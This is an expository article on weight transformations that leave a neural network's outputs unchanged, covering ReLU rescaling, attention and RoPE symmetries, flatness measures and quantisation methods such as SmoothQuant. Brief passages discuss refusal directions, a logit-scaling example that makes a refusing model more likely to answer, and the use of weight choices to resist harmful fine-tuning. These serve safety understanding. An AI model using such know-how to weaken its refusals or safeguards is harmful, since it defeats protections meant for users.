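# Changing a neural network's internal activations without changing its outputs

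## How weights can change while outputs stay the same

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the network then turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a probability for each possible next word. For almost every network in use, many different weight settings give exactly the same output for every input. Switching between these settings changes the intermediate numbers that the network computes, and is called a function-preserving transformation. Engineers use such transformations to compress language models, and researchers have proposed using them to make released models harder to misuse. The existence of equivalent weight settings also makes it harder to interpret a model's inner workings or find out where a model came from.

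Most neural networks consist of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, usually adds a list of constants (the biases), and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each entry of the result. Each entry belongs to one neuron, and the function's output for that entry is the neuron's activation. The next layer takes these activations as its input. More generally, an activation is any number or vector that a network computes between its input and its output. Without activation functions, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The simplest widely used activation function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

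### One neuron in numbers

For example, a ReLU neuron might have a single input of 1, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. Multiplying 1 by 2 gives 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive, so the activation is 2 and the output is 3 × 2 = 6. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 changes them to 20 and 0.3. The activation is then 20, but the output is still 0.3 × 20 = 6.

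The two neurons give the same output for every input. For an input of −1, the original neuron's value before ReLU is −2 and the altered neuron's is −20, but ReLU turns both into 0, so both outputs are 0. For any positive input, the altered neuron's activation is ten times the original and its outgoing weight is a tenth of the original, so the output is unchanged. This operation is called a rescaling, and the division that cancels the multiplication is called the compensation. If the neuron has a bias, the rescaling must multiply it by 10 too, because ReLU acts on the sum of the weighted input and the bias.

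The factor has to be positive. With a factor of −10, the weights become −20 and −0.3. An input of 1 then gives −20, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 0 instead of 6. Any positive factor works, and each neuron can have its own, so a layer of 4,000 ReLU neurons has 4,000 factors that can be changed independently without affecting the network's outputs.

### The general rule

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of the field, define the exact case with one equation:

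f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x)

Here θ stands for all the weights, g for the transformation, g·θ for the weights after the transformation, and x for the input. The equation has to hold for every input and every setting of the weights. A transformation that works for every θ follows from the architecture alone, so anyone who has the weights can apply it without data, further training or any knowledge of what the network has learned.

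Most of the known recipes follow one pattern. Let W₁ be the matrix of weights going into a layer of neurons and W₂ the matrix of weights coming out of it. Then

(W₂, W₁) → (W₂g⁻¹, gW₁)

and the bias of the first layer, if there is one, goes from b₁ to gb₁. If no activation function stands between the two matrices, g can be any invertible matrix, meaning any matrix whose effect another matrix can undo. The product W₂g⁻¹gW₁ is just W₂W₁. This is a change of basis, and it can mix neurons together as well as rescale them. Suppose two such neurons have activations 2 and 5 and outgoing weights 3 and 1, for an output of 11. Replace the first activation with the sum of the two and the second with the difference, which gives 7 and −3. Outgoing weights of 2 and 1 then restore the output, since 14 − 3 = 11, and they do so for any other pair of activations as well.

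Put ReLU between the matrices and the trick breaks. ReLU turns the −3 into 0 and the output becomes 14. For compensation to be possible, g must pass through the activation function: applying g before the function must have the same effect as applying some fixed matrix after it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, write this condition as σ∘A = B∘σ, where σ is the activation function, A the matrix before it and B the matrix after it. (B need not equal A. If the activation function cubes its input, doubling the input multiplies the result by eight.)

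They then prove that for practically any non-linear function σ that acts on each neuron separately, A can only reorder the neurons (a permutation) and multiply each one by a factor. It cannot combine them. They differentiate both sides of the condition and suppose that one row of A combines two neurons. The slope on the left would then vary with the value of the second neuron while the right-hand side stayed fixed. The two sides could be equal only if σ had the same slope everywhere, which would make it linear.

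Godfrey and colleagues transformed the weights of one layer in a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They then froze everything up to and including that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data) to see whether they could learn to compensate. The network lost much less accuracy when the transformation was a permutation with random positive scaling factors than when it was a random rotation, a change of basis that keeps lengths and angles. Unlike the permutation and scaling, the rotation can't be undone for every input by any choice of the next layer's matrix, because a ReLU is applied before that matrix.

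### What each component allows

Permutation works for every activation function that treats all neurons alike. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights only reorders the terms in the next layer's sums. The allowed scaling factors depend on the activation function. For ReLU, any positive factor works. Tanh, an S-shaped curve that is symmetric about zero, allows only −1, because reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output.

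GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, looks almost like ReLU on a graph, but rescaling a GELU neuron by any factor other than 1 changes its outputs. If the neuron in the earlier example used GELU instead of ReLU, the rescaling would change its output from 5.86 to 6.00 for an input of 1, and from 0.35 to 0.59 for an input of 0.1. Godfrey and colleagues measured how far GELU is from allowing rescaling and found that, for typical inputs and large factors, the error settles at about 0.127 times the factor.

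This would be bad news for rescaling in language models, where smooth activation functions are common, if it were not for a detail of their design. Current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention (described below) and blocks of ordinary neurons. Many of them use a gated block, or gated MLP, for the neurons. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on compression, gives the formula:

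[σ(XW_gate) ⊙ (XW_up)] W_down

Two matrices, W_gate and W_up, take in the same input X. The block applies a smooth activation function σ to the W_gate result, multiplies it entry by entry (⊙) with the W_up result, and then applies W_down. Rescaling the gate branch generally changes the output, for the same reason as with GELU. The W_up branch is linear, so multiplying one of its channels by 10 and dividing the matching weights in W_down by 10 leaves the output the same. A negative factor also works. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko et al., 2025) uses this rescaling to prepare language models for storage and computation in small integers. The linear branch's channels can't be mixed with each other, because the entry-by-entry product ties each one to a particular gate.

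Attention moves information between positions in a text. It has several heads, and each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token (a word or part of a word). The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, and the head averages the values in those proportions. An output matrix then multiplies the average, and the result is passed on.

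Attention uses queries and keys only through their dot products, so multiplying every query by 10 and dividing every key by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged. More generally, the queries can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the keys are multiplied by the matching inverse. A head's values can also be multiplied by any invertible matrix, because averaging across tokens treats every coordinate of the value vector alike and the head's output matrix can then undo the change. Van Breugel and colleagues use this freedom with a separate matrix for each head. In models where several query heads share one set of keys and values, those heads must also share the transformation.

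The query-key freedom is much smaller in most current models because they represent word order with rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score between two tokens then contains a rotation matrix that depends on the distance between them. This matrix sits between the query weights and the key weights, so a transformation and its inverse no longer cancel unless the transformation commutes with every such rotation, meaning that applying the two in either order gives the same result.

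*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) works out which changes still leave the outputs the same. Within each pair of coordinates, the query and key can be rotated through the same angle, and the query can be multiplied by a factor if the key is divided by it. Stretching one coordinate of a pair more than the other does not preserve the outputs, and neither does mixing pairs. For a head with 128 coordinates, the number of freely adjustable quantities drops from 128 × 128 = 16,384 to 128. The older sinusoidal encoding does not reduce this number, because it only adds a position signal to the input before attention begins.

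Papers on compression have found the same restriction. *WUSH-KV* (2026), on compressing stored keys and values, explains that coordinate pairs can't be mixed because they rotate at different speeds. The theorem in van Breugel and colleagues is slightly too broad because, as stated, it also allows mirror reflections of a coordinate pair. A reflection turns a clockwise rotation into an anticlockwise one, so it does not commute with the rotation, and the narrower group of Tran and colleagues is correct. Some models also normalise queries and keys before applying RoPE. If that normalisation must stay unchanged, *WUSH-KV* allows only sign flips of whole coordinate pairs, although rewriting the normalisation's learned factors might allow a few more changes.

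| Component | What one may do to the first set of weights | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers in a row | Any invertible matrix | Inverse matrix on the next layer |
| ReLU neurons | Positive factor for each neuron; permutation | Divide the outgoing weights by the factor; same reordering |
| tanh neurons | Sign flip for each neuron; permutation | Flip the outgoing weights; same reordering |
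| GELU neurons | Permutation only | Same reordering |
| Gated MLP | Any non-zero factor for each channel of the linear branch; permutation of both branches together | Divide the matching weights of W_down; same reordering |
| Weights feeding batch normalisation | Positive factor for each neuron | None, since the normalisation removes the factor |
| Query and key, no rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix for each head | Transposed inverse on the other side |
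| Query and key, with rotary encoding | Turn and rescale each coordinate pair | Same turn and inverse factor on the other side |
| Value and output | Any invertible matrix for each head | Inverse matrix on the output weights |
| Whole attention heads | Permutation | Same reordering of the output weights |

Rotating the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, also leaves the outputs of many transformers unchanged, provided that the weights in all the layers change to match.

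The table's list is complete for a single attention layer with rotary encoding, apart from a negligible set of special weights. Tran and colleagues prove that if two such layers compute the same function, reordering heads and applying the transformations in the table turns one into the other. They note that nobody has yet given a complete account for all the layers of a deep model together.

Some networks allow more changes to their weights than others without any change in outputs. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studies networks with one layer of tanh neurons. For almost all weights in these networks, only sign flips and reorderings preserve the outputs. The exceptions are networks with a redundant neuron. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything. If two neurons have the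 same incoming weight and bias, their outgoing weights can be any pair with the same total, such as 1 and 2 or 100 and −97. Weights picked at random would almost never be exceptions, but trained weights are not picked at random, so Farrugia-Roberts argues that exceptions may turn up in practice. ReLU networks also have exceptions. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a neuron with incoming weight 0, whose activation is 0 for every input whether its bias is 0 or −1. Rescaling and reordering cannot turn one version into the other.

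A designer can also prevent weights from changing without affecting the outputs. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024), Lim, Putterman and colleagues fixed some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values during training, in a different pattern for each neuron, so that no two neurons were interchangeable. They prove that this rules out permutations and believe, but do not prove, that it also rules out rescaling.

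### Exact preservation and its neighbours

Suppose someone leaves the weights of the ReLU neuron at 2 and 3 and adds two steps to the program, one that multiplies the activation by 10 and one that divides it by 10. The output is the same for every input, but the weights have not changed. van Breugel and colleagues distinguish added steps from transformations merged into the weights because added steps take computing time whenever the model runs, and merged transformations do not. They sometimes accept the extra computation. For example, they want to mix channels just before W_down in the gated block, but the weights before that point cannot absorb the mixing, so the model does it while it runs. The distinction matters more for security than for speed, because anyone who has the model can find an added step and its inverse and delete both, while a merged transformation leaves no separate step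 to delete.

Some weight changes preserve the output only for certain inputs. If the neuron's incoming weight changes from 2 to 1 and it gains a bias of 1, an input of 1 still produces an activation of 2 and an output of 6, but an input of 2 now produces an output of 9 instead of 12. Zhao and colleagues call such changes data-dependent and show that they are far more common than changes that preserve the output for every input. In a two-layer network whose activation function never returns zero, any invertible matrix can be applied to the first layer and compensated for so that the output stays the same for one chosen input, even when the activation function prevents this for inputs in general. They also describe changes that preserve only an average over the data while individual outputs change. If a developer compares two models on 10,000 prompts and finds no difference, the test shows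 only that the models match on those prompts. Showing that they match on all other prompts, including ones an attacker thinks of later, requires an algebraic argument.

Some rescalings do change the output, but only by a constant factor. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) calls two networks proportional if one always gives k times the output of the other, f′(x) = k·f(x). A proportional ReLU network can be built by multiplying the weights of each layer l by a positive factor c_l, and the layer's bias by the product of all the factors up to and including c_l. This multiplies the final output by the product of all the factors. (If that product is exactly 1, the result is an ordinary rescaling and the function does not change.) Weight growth during long training makes networks worse at learning new material, so the paper's method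 shrinks each layer part of the way back towards its initial size at every step. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, test accuracy right after scaling stayed the same at every scaling ratio tested. Scaling the weights without adjusting the biases to match lowered it.

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number does not change its accuracy, because the classifier picks the label with the highest score and that label stays the same. A language model usually samples from probabilities, which this scaling does change. Suppose the first word of a reply can begin either a refusal, with a score of 2, or an answer, with a score of 1. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 73% and 27%. Multiplying the scores by 0.1 keeps the refusal as the top choice but changes the probabilities to about 52% and 48%, so a user who asks the same question a few times will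 probably get the answer. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. This preserves the output exactly if "output" means the probabilities, but not if it means the raw scores.

The last complication is that computer arithmetic is inexact. The weight 0.3 has no exact binary representation, so the computer stores a close approximation. Scaling by a power of two avoids this problem, but scaling by any factor can push a number out of range. The largest number that half precision, a common 16-bit format, can represent is 65,504, so a factor of 10,000 would push an activation of 10 past the limit. Even permuting the neurons can change the last digits, because it reorders the additions and the computer rounds after each one. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore require the outputs to be the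 same only "up to computational errors".

Coarse rounding can make the errors large. Rounding the weights of the ReLU neuron to whole numbers leaves the original pair, 2 and 3, unchanged, with an output of 6. The rescaled pair, 20 and 0.3, becomes 20 and 0, with an output of 0. Two mathematically equivalent models can therefore behave differently after compression. Compression methods use this effect by choosing, from all the equivalent sets of weights, one that rounds well. At ordinary precision the difference in outputs is normally tiny, but it could still change the next word when two candidates are almost tied, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Someone who needs a transformed model to behave identically should test it at the precision it will run at.

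### What outputs fix and what they leave open

If two sets of weights give the same output for every input, any property defined by outputs alone must be the same for both. These properties include whether a model refuses a request, its factual errors, its test scores and its ability to explain how to make a poison. A prompt that gets the original model to answer a harmful question will work on the transformed model with the same probability. An exact function-preserving transformation therefore cannot, by itself, make a model behave more or less safely.

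Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that if a function-preserving transformation changes a quantity computed from a model's activations, that quantity is a property of the particular set of weights, not of the function. One of their examples is the "refusal direction", a vector that Arditi and colleagues obtained by subtracting one average activation from another and then used to control whether a model refuses. Arditi and colleagues sometimes added the vector to the activations, which made its length matter, and sometimes removed the activations' component along it, for which only its direction mattered. Yao and colleagues accept both uses but observe that they rest on different assumptions about which changes to the activations count as mere redescription, and that a conclusion about "the" refusal direction hides this difference.

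Multiplying an attention head's queries by 10 and dividing its keys by 10 makes every dot product between two queries 100 times larger but leaves the residual stream unchanged. Transforming the queries by a general invertible matrix, with a compensating change to the keys, also changes the angles between queries. The angle between two query vectors therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach. Yao and colleagues show that this remains true under rotary encoding, which allows fewer such transformations. Angles in the residual stream stay the same, so these transformations give no reason to distrust those angles.

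A function-preserving transformation can change a network's weights and activations, and so it can also change the results of later operations, such as rounding the weights, averaging them with another model's, or training the network further. Training is affected because the size of each step depends on the current weights, so two networks that compute the same function can start to diverge after the first update. For safety, the transformation does nothing against an attacker who only sends prompts, since the outputs are the same. However, someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy and modify, has to work with the weights the developer released, so the developer's choice of weights could make a difference unless the attacker can undo the transformation.

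## Rescaled weights and the flatness of a trained network

Training a network means lowering its loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the correct answers on the training data. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. Training moves downhill and stops near a minimum. A large network has many minima with almost the same training loss, but some generalise better, meaning they do better on new data. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that these minima lie in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Weights that tolerate small errors can be written with fewer digits, and a solution with a short description is less likely to have memorised chance details of the training data. Experiments about twenty years later seemed to support the proposal, as the minima that generalised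 well tended to be flatter than those that did not.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the usual measures of flatness depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights a ReLU network has. Rescaling the weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp by these measures without changing the function the network computes.

### The curvature of one neuron

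The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian is a square table showing how each slope changes as each weight changes. At a minimum all the slopes are zero, so the Hessian determines how steeply the loss curves upward in each direction. The largest curvature is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is a common measure of sharpness.

Take the network f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁x) and a single training example, with input 1 and target 1. If the loss is half the squared error and w₁ is positive, then

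L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 is a minimum. At such a point the Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places, so its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The zero belongs to the direction that leads from one equivalent pair to the next, along which the loss does not change. Rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (c, 1/c) therefore gives a largest curvature of

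c² + 1/c²

This is 2 at c = 1 and about 100 at c = 10, although the predictions are the same. Adding 0.1 to w₂ at (1, 1) raises the output to 1.1 and the loss to 0.005. The same change at (10, 0.1) raises the output to 2 and the loss to 0.5, a hundred times as much. Adding 0.1 to w₁ instead raises the loss to only 0.00005 in the rescaled network, so rescaling has made the loss sharper in w₂ and flatter in w₁.

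The same sum of squares appears in larger networks. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that if a network fits its training data exactly, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues equals the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. In the one-neuron network, that gradient is (1/c, c).

Dinh and colleagues prove the general result for any ReLU network with one hidden layer. When the first layer's weights are multiplied by α and the second layer's are divided by α, the first layer's part of the Hessian is divided by α² and the second layer's part is multiplied by α². Unless the Hessian is zero, a suitable choice of α can make its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

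Other definitions of flatness also fail. One uses the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Rescaling can shrink the first layer until the point where all its weights are zero lies within that distance, and at that point the network gives the same output for every input. Another definition uses the volume of the region around the minimum where the loss is nearly constant. This volume is infinite for every minimum because the valley of equivalent weights never ends, so all minima count as equally flat. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar failure for a version of the first definition that searches only a random subset of directions.

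If one minimum generalises better than another, rescaling the weights can make it the sharper of the two without changing how well it generalises. Low curvature by itself therefore cannot be the reason a network generalises. This is compatible with the observation that, among the minima that training reaches, flatter ones often generalise better, since training might reach only certain members of each family of equivalent weights.

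### Measures that rescaling cannot change

One reply is to use a measure of sharpness that rescaling doesn't change. *ASAM* (2021) introduces adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move by a fixed fraction of its own size instead of by a fixed amount. Raising both weights by 10% turns (1, 1) into (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) into (11, 0.11). The output is 1.21 in both cases, so the loss rises by the same amount. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) takes the smallest sharpness among all rescaled versions of a network. In the one-neuron example, this minimum is 2 for every c.

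More recent proposals measure flatness in a different space. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all versions of a network that differ only by rescaling or permutation as a single point, and offers theorems that link flatness in that space to generalisation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses Fisher information, which measures a small change in the weights by how much it changes the network's predicted probabilities.

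A measure that is unaffected by rescaling may still change under another transformation that preserves the network's function. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) gives an example from the last layer of a classifier. Adding the same list of numbers to every row of the weight matrix shifts all the scores by the same amount, so the softmax output stays the same, but a bound used as a stand-in for flatness can grow without limit. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats scale invariance as desirable but does not require it, partly because rescaling is only one of many transformations that preserve the function. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) calls scale invariance necessary but not sufficient. This stricter position seems right for explaining generalisation, which depends only on the function. A measure that depends on scale could still be a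 useful rule of thumb for comparing networks trained in the same way.

### Does the repaired measure predict generalisation?

*ASAM* reported that adaptive sharpness tracks generalisation more closely than the older measure, but its evidence came from small image datasets. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger models to see whether flatter networks have lower test error and, if not, whether the flattest ones at least do well.

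Neither held. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative. A negative correlation means flatter models make more errors. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model first trained to match images with captions, sharpness did not show which had the lowest error on ImageNet, and the flatter versions did consistently worse on several sets of unusual images, such as sketches. For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04.

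Andriushchenko and colleagues then returned to small images, training 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and keeping those with at most 1% training error. For the convolutional networks, sharpness correlated strongly with test error when they compared only networks trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the researchers first normalised the networks' output scores. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68. Sharpness mostly reflected the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A high learning rate gives flatter minima, but in fine-tuning it can destroy useful features from earlier training.

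They also studied a model simple enough to solve by hand, in which each input has a single effective weight, the product of two trained weights. In this model, one scale-invariant measure reduces to the sum of the sizes of the effective weights, and another to the largest size. The sum is a good guide when only a few inputs matter, and the largest size is a good guide when many do. Rescaling changes neither measure, so the choice between them depends on the data rather than on invariance.

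Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for two-layer ReLU networks. They prove that flatness guarantees generalisation in some settings. In others, some of the flattest networks fail to generalise, and training methods designed to find flat networks sometimes produce ones that generalise and sometimes don't. These methods can therefore help for reasons other than flatness. Dinh and colleagues' objection can be answered, but the answer does not establish the general claim that flat minima generalise better.

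### Uncertainty estimates

Some methods also use curvature to estimate how confident a network should be. The Laplace approximation replaces the single trained set of weights with a bell curve of plausible weights around it, narrow where the loss curves steeply and wide where it is flat. The bell curve also depends on the prior precision, which sets how strongly the method favours weights near zero. The standard version uses the same prior precision for every weight. Rescaling changes the curvature but not this assumption, so the two no longer match.

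*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) examines a common procedure for choosing the prior precision from the training data. For the one-neuron network with input 1 and a noise variance of 1, the paper's formula gives a prior precision of 0.41 at c = 1 and 0.01 at c = 10.

They then trained a small ReLU network to recognise items of clothing and made 20 randomly rescaled copies. The copies' raw scores agreed to within 0.00001. After the Laplace approximation, two copies' probabilities for the same class and image differed by as much as 26 percentage points. The chosen prior precision varied by a factor of four across the copies, far more than it did when they retrained the network from scratch.

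Their solution is to rescale every neuron until its incoming and outgoing weights have a fixed balance before applying the approximation. With equal balance, (10, 0.1) returns to (1, 1), as does every other version of that network. In the clothing test, this reduced the largest difference in probability to about one in a million. An image classifier that was 77% accurate had an average confidence of only 53% under the standard method. Balancing raised its confidence to 64% without meaningfully changing its accuracy.

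The method requires ReLU or a similar activation function and a network without normalisation layers, which rules out most current language models. Pal and Rai could apply it only to the last layer of networks with batch normalisation. Those networks were already close to balanced after training, so balancing hardly changed their predictions.

### An architecture that ignores the scale of its activations

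Another approach is to design the network so that the scale of its activations has no effect. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) treats scale much as physicists treat units. Two quantities can be added only if they scale in the same way, and the input to a function such as softmax should have no units. Their Gauge-Canonical Transformer (GCT) follows these rules by normalising the residual stream to a fixed size after every addition.

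To test it, they multiplied the hidden state of trained models with 124 million weights by a constant between 0.01 and 100, either at the start of the network or halfway through, without changing the weights. GCT's loss on held-out text stayed at 3.118 throughout. An earlier design, nGPT, which also normalises its hidden state, stayed at 3.119, so the property is not unique to GCT. A conventional transformer also started at 3.118, but its loss rose to 10.58 when they made the hidden state ten times smaller halfway through and to 5.24 when they made it ten times larger. Its later layers normalise their input from the residual stream, but what they add back does not scale with the stream. The stream's earlier contents are then too small or too large relative to the additions. Because nothing compensates for the multiplication in a conventional transformer, it is not a function-preserving transformation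 there.

Kim and colleagues also stored the residual stream of models with a billion weights as 8-bit integers. With one scale for all the tokens in a layer, GCT's loss rose by 0.009, compared with 3.0 to 5.5 for three conventional designs. Giving each token its own scale cut the increase for the conventional designs to 0.05 or less, so most of GCT's advantage is available without a new architecture.

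### The same function, trained further

Weight scale still affects training in an architecture whose outputs don't depend on it. If multiplying a weight matrix by 10 leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient with respect to that matrix becomes ten times smaller, because a step of a given size is now a smaller fraction of the matrix. Rescaling an ordinary ReLU network likewise divides the gradient for the enlarged weights by the scaling factor and multiplies the gradient for the shrunken weights by it.

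Suppose someone fine-tunes the one-neuron network so that an input of 1 gives 2 instead of 1. Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, here 0.1, from each weight.

| | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Gradient | (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −10) |
| After the step | (1.1, 1.1) | (10.01, 1.1) |
| New output | 1.21 | 11.01 |
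| Loss, which was 0.5 | 0.31 | 40.6 |

The step improves the original network but makes the rescaled one far worse. The small weight grows to eleven times its size, while the large one changes by a tenth of a percent.

The difference depends on how the network is trained. With a learning rate of 0.001, a step takes the rescaled network's output from 1 to 1.10, so training works again. Adam, a popular optimiser, adjusts for the size of the gradient, so its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the original network's output becomes 1.21 and the rescaled network's becomes 2.02, so they still differ, but the output no longer explodes. Under Kim and colleagues' unit rules, an update should scale in the same way as the weight it changes. Multiplying each gradient by the square of its weight achieves this here. The rescaled network then moves to (11,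 0.11), and its output is 1.21, the same as the original's.

Two networks with identical outputs can respond very differently to the same further training. Before 2017, engineers were already switching to equivalent weights whose curvature made training easier. Researchers have since tried raising curvature to obstruct harmful fine-tuning, and have looked for equivalent weights with smaller gradients to protect the privacy of deleted training data.

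## Shrinking activation ranges for compression and for cryptographic proofs

Rounding a network's numbers, like training it further, can affect two equivalent sets of weights very differently. Companies round language models to make them smaller. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 175 billion weights takes up 350 GB, which needs five graphics chips with 80 GB of memory each. This rounding, called quantisation, stores the numbers in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4, but reduces accuracy somewhat. The drop in accuracy depends on how widely the activations range, and a function-preserving transformation can narrow that range. A narrower range also reduces the computation needed to prove cryptographically that a particular model produced an output.

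### Why a few large activations spoil the rounding

To quantise a list of numbers X, a program divides each one by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With N bits, the usual step size is

Δ = max|X| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

so the largest number lands on the largest available integer, which is 127 for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits. Suppose the list is 100, 1, 0.5 and −0.3. At 8 bits the step is 0.79 and the stored integers are 127, 1, 1 and 0, so 1 and 0.5 have become the same number and −0.3 has vanished. At 4 bits the step is 14.3, and everything except the 100 becomes 0.

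Rounding only the weights works well even at 4 bits, but the chip still multiplies in 16 bits. Using the chip's faster integer arithmetic requires rounding the activations too. Activations are different for every input, so they have to be rounded by a simple rule while the model runs.

The activations of large language models look much like the list above. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes outliers about 100 times as large as most other activations, in the same few channels (coordinates of the activation vector) for every token. In OPT-66B, a language model from Meta, rounding the activations to 8 bits cut average accuracy on four tests from 69.5% to 33.1%. Giving each token its own step size didn't help, because every token has outliers. Per-token steps were enough for the billion-weight models that Kim and colleagues tested, but those models were too small to have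 systematic outliers, which emerge only above about 6.7 billion weights.

Giving each channel its own step size brought accuracy back to 69.4%, but this doesn't suit the hardware. A matrix multiplication adds up products across channels, and the chip can factor the step size out of that sum only if all the channels share it.

### Moving the outliers into the weights

Xiao and colleagues therefore rescale the channels before the model runs. If X holds the activations entering a layer and W the layer's weights, then

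Y = XW = (X diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) W)

Here s is a list of positive factors, one per channel, and diag(s) is the matrix with those factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first bracket divides each activation channel by its factor, and the second multiplies the matching row of weights by the same factor. The division usually adds no computation at run time, because the preceding normalisation layer already multiplies each channel by a learned number, and the division can be folded into that number.

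The factor for channel j is

s_j = max|X_j|^a / max|W_j|^(1−a)

where a controls how much of the difficulty moves from the activations to the weights. Take a channel whose activations reach 100 and whose weights reach 1. With a = 0.5, the factor is 10, and both maxima become 10. With a = 1, the factor is 100, and the outlier has simply moved into the weights, which are then hard to round. Xiao and colleagues found that 0.5 works well for most models and used 0.75 for one with unusually many outliers. They estimated the activation maxima from 512 sample sentences. A poor estimate would make the rounding worse, but it could not change the unrounded outputs, since the equation holds for any s.

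SmoothQuant made 8-bit activations practical. Compared with the 16-bit version, it halved memory use and ran up to 1.56 times as fast, with negligible loss of accuracy. It also let a model with 530 billion weights run on a single machine with eight chips.

Rescaling fails at 4 bits. In the example, the outlier channel still reaches 10 after rescaling, so the step is 1.43 and any activation smaller than 0.71 becomes 0. On Llama-2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, 4-bit SmoothQuant raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 5.5 to 83. *DFRot* (2024) explains that rescaling moves outliers from activations to weights without removing them, and that very large outliers leave no good balance between the two.

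### Why the residual stream can turn

A rotation can spread an outlier over all the channels. Take a vector with four coordinates and replace each coordinate with half the sum of all four, after flipping some of the signs in a suitable pattern:

H = ½ ×

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A Hadamard matrix is a rotation whose entries all have the same absolute value. The 4×4 version turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Both vectors have length 8, but the largest coordinate has halved. With 4,096 coordinates, a lone outlier shrinks by a factor of 64.

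Rotation helps when the other coordinates carry information. At 4 bits, (8, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) has a rounding step of 1.14 and rounds to (8, 0, 0, 0). Rotating it first gives (4.25, 3.25, 4.25, 4.25), with a step of 0.61. Rounding that vector and rotating it back gives about (7.89, 0.61, −0.61, 0.61), so the small values are kept with an error of 0.11 each.

For the rotation to leave a language model's outputs unchanged, it has to get past the normalisation between layers. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, called a gain. Write the stream as a row vector x, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix, so that QQᵀ = I. Ignoring the gains and a constant factor, RMSNorm(x) is x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Rotation keeps the length the same:

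‖xQ‖² = xQQᵀxᵀ = xxᵀ = ‖x‖²

It follows that

RMSNorm(xQ) = xQ/‖xQ‖ = (x/‖x‖)Q = RMSNorm(x)Q

Rotating before the normalisation therefore has the same effect as rotating after it. Replacing the weights W that multiply the result with QᵀW then leaves the layer's output unchanged, because RMSNorm(x)QQᵀW = RMSNorm(x)W. A general invertible matrix would change the length of x by an amount that depends on x, so applying it before the normalisation would not have the same effect as applying it after.

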